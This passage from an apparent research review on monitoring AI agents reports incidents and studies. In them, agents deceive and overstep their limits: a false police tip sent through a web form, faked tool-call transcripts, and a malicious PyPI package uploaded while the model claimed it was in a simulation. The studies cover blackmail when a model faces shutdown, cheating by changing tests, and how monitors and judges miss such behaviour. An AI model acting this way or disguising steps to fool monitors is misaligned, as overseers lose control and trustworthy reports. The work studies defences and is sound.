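Claude sent the false tip by opening a page, typing into a form and pressing a button. Agents do the same in many harmless tasks, so the tip would have been hard to spot even if Claude had sent fifty of them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

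Hodoscope's summaries could make this worse. They omit details so that similar actions are grouped together, and "Submitted a web form / For completing the assigned task" would describe both a false police tip and a hotel enquiry. Embedding the full text of each submission would preserve the difference but might group actions by topic again. An operator could use summaries for most actions and full text for the few that reach outsiders.

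Comparing what the agent wrote with what it had read earlier in the same run would also help. Bot Mutiny reports that the tip mentioned "someone matching the description", but the page contained no description of a suspect. A language model could check whether the earlier steps support each factual claim in a submission, although somebody would first have to think of that check.

Agents can also deliberately make a harmful step look ordinary. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident learned to fake their tool calls, so that the transcript recorded one command while another ran. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". The cases they saw were small tests, and the setup steps were still visible, but they can't rule out having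 missed subtler ones.

Comparing transcripts with each other helps little when the transcripts are false. The operator would need a separate record that the agent can't edit, such as network traffic logged outside its container. A mismatch between that record and the transcript is suspicious whatever command the agent ran.

An agent's stated reasoning can also mislead a monitor without any tampering. In the most serious of the four Claude incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. It obtained an email address, registered an account and published a package, all routine steps for software developers. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation.

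Anthropic later tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. New monitors that read the model's reasoning after the fact caught the others but missed this one, because they accepted the claim that nothing was real. Separate live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

The exercise was supposed to have no internet access, so the baseline for a correctly isolated run is zero contacts with public websites. Even one contact is an anomaly, however ordinary the request looks and whatever the model writes about it.

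For exercises that do allow internet access, an operator could have a language model judge the results of tool calls without seeing the agent's reasoning. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the results one at a time, they were much more likely to recognise that a system was real than the original had been. The idea is promising, but this isn't evidence that such a monitor would work, because the copies were not a deployed monitor.

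### How prompted and trained monitors handle unfamiliar failures

An operator could avoid comparison groups by prompting a language model to look for misbehaviour of any kind. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models as monitors on 3,010 examples. Half contained misbehaviour, and each of these had a harmless counterpart for the same task. The examples covered safety violations, answers biased by hints from the user, and specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole in how its work is judged.

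Individual monitors missed from under 10% to about 70% of the misbehaviour. Those that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). Explicit safety violations were the easiest to detect. Most monitors missed many of the biased answers, perhaps because a hint's influence spreads through the reasoning and leaves no single suspicious sentence. Results on specification gaming varied widely between models.

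Requiring a monitor to quote evidence made it miss fewer safety violations but raise far more false alarms. Most of the 22 models are well behind today's best, partly because Yang and colleagues focused on models cheap enough to run continuously. Stronger monitors would probably miss less.

Training a monitor on known misbehaviour helped only with similar cases. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to detect insecure code and other safety violations in programming. Its miss rate on new examples of the same kind fell from 59% to zero, with a false alarm rate of 3%, but its miss rate on specification gaming in code rose to 86%.

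After they trained it on their full collection of 153,581 examples, the model still missed 70% of unseen specification gaming, compared with 49% before any training. It also raised fewer false alarms overall, so some of the extra misses may reflect a stricter threshold rather than a worse ranking. An operator who deployed the trained model without adjusting its threshold would still have caught less of the unfamiliar misbehaviour.

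Monitors that read a model's activations had similar trouble in Zenity Labs' *Agents can do destructive actions unprompted*. The researchers first compared a normal model with a copy deliberately trained to misbehave. A detector based on the difference between their activations distinguished the two models perfectly. But it had learned to recognise the altered model rather than the misbehaviour, so it didn't respond when the normal model misbehaved, either because the researchers had written the start of a harmful answer for it or because it was under pressure in an agent task.

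In another test, the researchers started a harmful answer for the model and predicted from its activations whether it would continue or correct itself. They used 500 examples of medical, legal and security advice. The best classifier had an AUROC of 0.80, and its accuracy was about 5 percentage points above the 76% achieved by always predicting a correction. The same activations predicted the topic almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. When the researchers trained the classifier on one topic and tested it on another, it failed on five of the six pairs.

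The last test used activations that correspond to emotions. A model discovered that it was about to be shut down and that it could blackmail the executive responsible. Its "desperation" signal rose as the situation escalated. However, two runs had identical text for the first 12,704 tokens, and their activations were also identical until the text diverged. The signal therefore couldn't provide early warning of which run would escalate.

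Artificially strengthening the "desperation" signal raised the blackmail rate from about 5% to 20%, but a random change of the same size raised it to 17%. Strengthening signals for unrelated subjects, such as geography, also raised it. The desperation signal therefore isn't good evidence of what causes blackmail.

Zenity Labs concludes that such detectors work only on data close to their training data, and that operators need detectors built from their own agents' runs. Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the failed transfers support it. Those failures are also consistent with Naagarajan and Streif's better results from activations, since their detector used successful runs of the agent it was monitoring and needed no examples of failures.

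No study has compared Hodoscope, anomaly detectors, prompted judges and trained monitors on the same unfamiliar failures. *AutoMonitor-Bench* measures how much misbehaviour a monitor misses, while the tests of Hodoscope measure how soon a reviewer finds one example. A monitor could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### Giving the findings to a judge

Once a reviewer has found a new kind of misbehaviour, a language model can look for it in every run. Zhong and colleagues tried this on ImpossibleBench by adding six examples found with Hodoscope to the model's prompt. The prompt already included an instruction to look for cheating and a statement that changing the tests was never acceptable. They measured recall at a 5% false alarm rate.

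| Judge | AUROC without examples | AUROC with examples | Recall without examples | Recall with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86% | 58% |

The examples helped the two weaker judges somewhat, but the best judge caught far fewer cheats with them. Zhong and colleagues suggest that strong judges already recognise the patterns in the examples, and that seeing them may narrow the judges' attention to those patterns. The researchers tested only one set of six examples, so a different set might do less harm.

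Even a strong judge may need to be told that a behaviour is a problem, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with `git log`. For a new exploit, an operator could therefore add one sentence to the judge's prompt stating what is wrong, and test the old and new prompts on the same reviewed runs before switching. Those runs should include other kinds of failure, because a prompt that improves detection of copied fixes might reduce detection of rewritten tests.

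The confirmed findings can also help rank the 24 candidate monitors. On Commit0, for example, the strict rule matched 163 of MiniMax-M2.5's actions, which is enough to show which candidates flag copying from version history, but not which would flag a false police tip.
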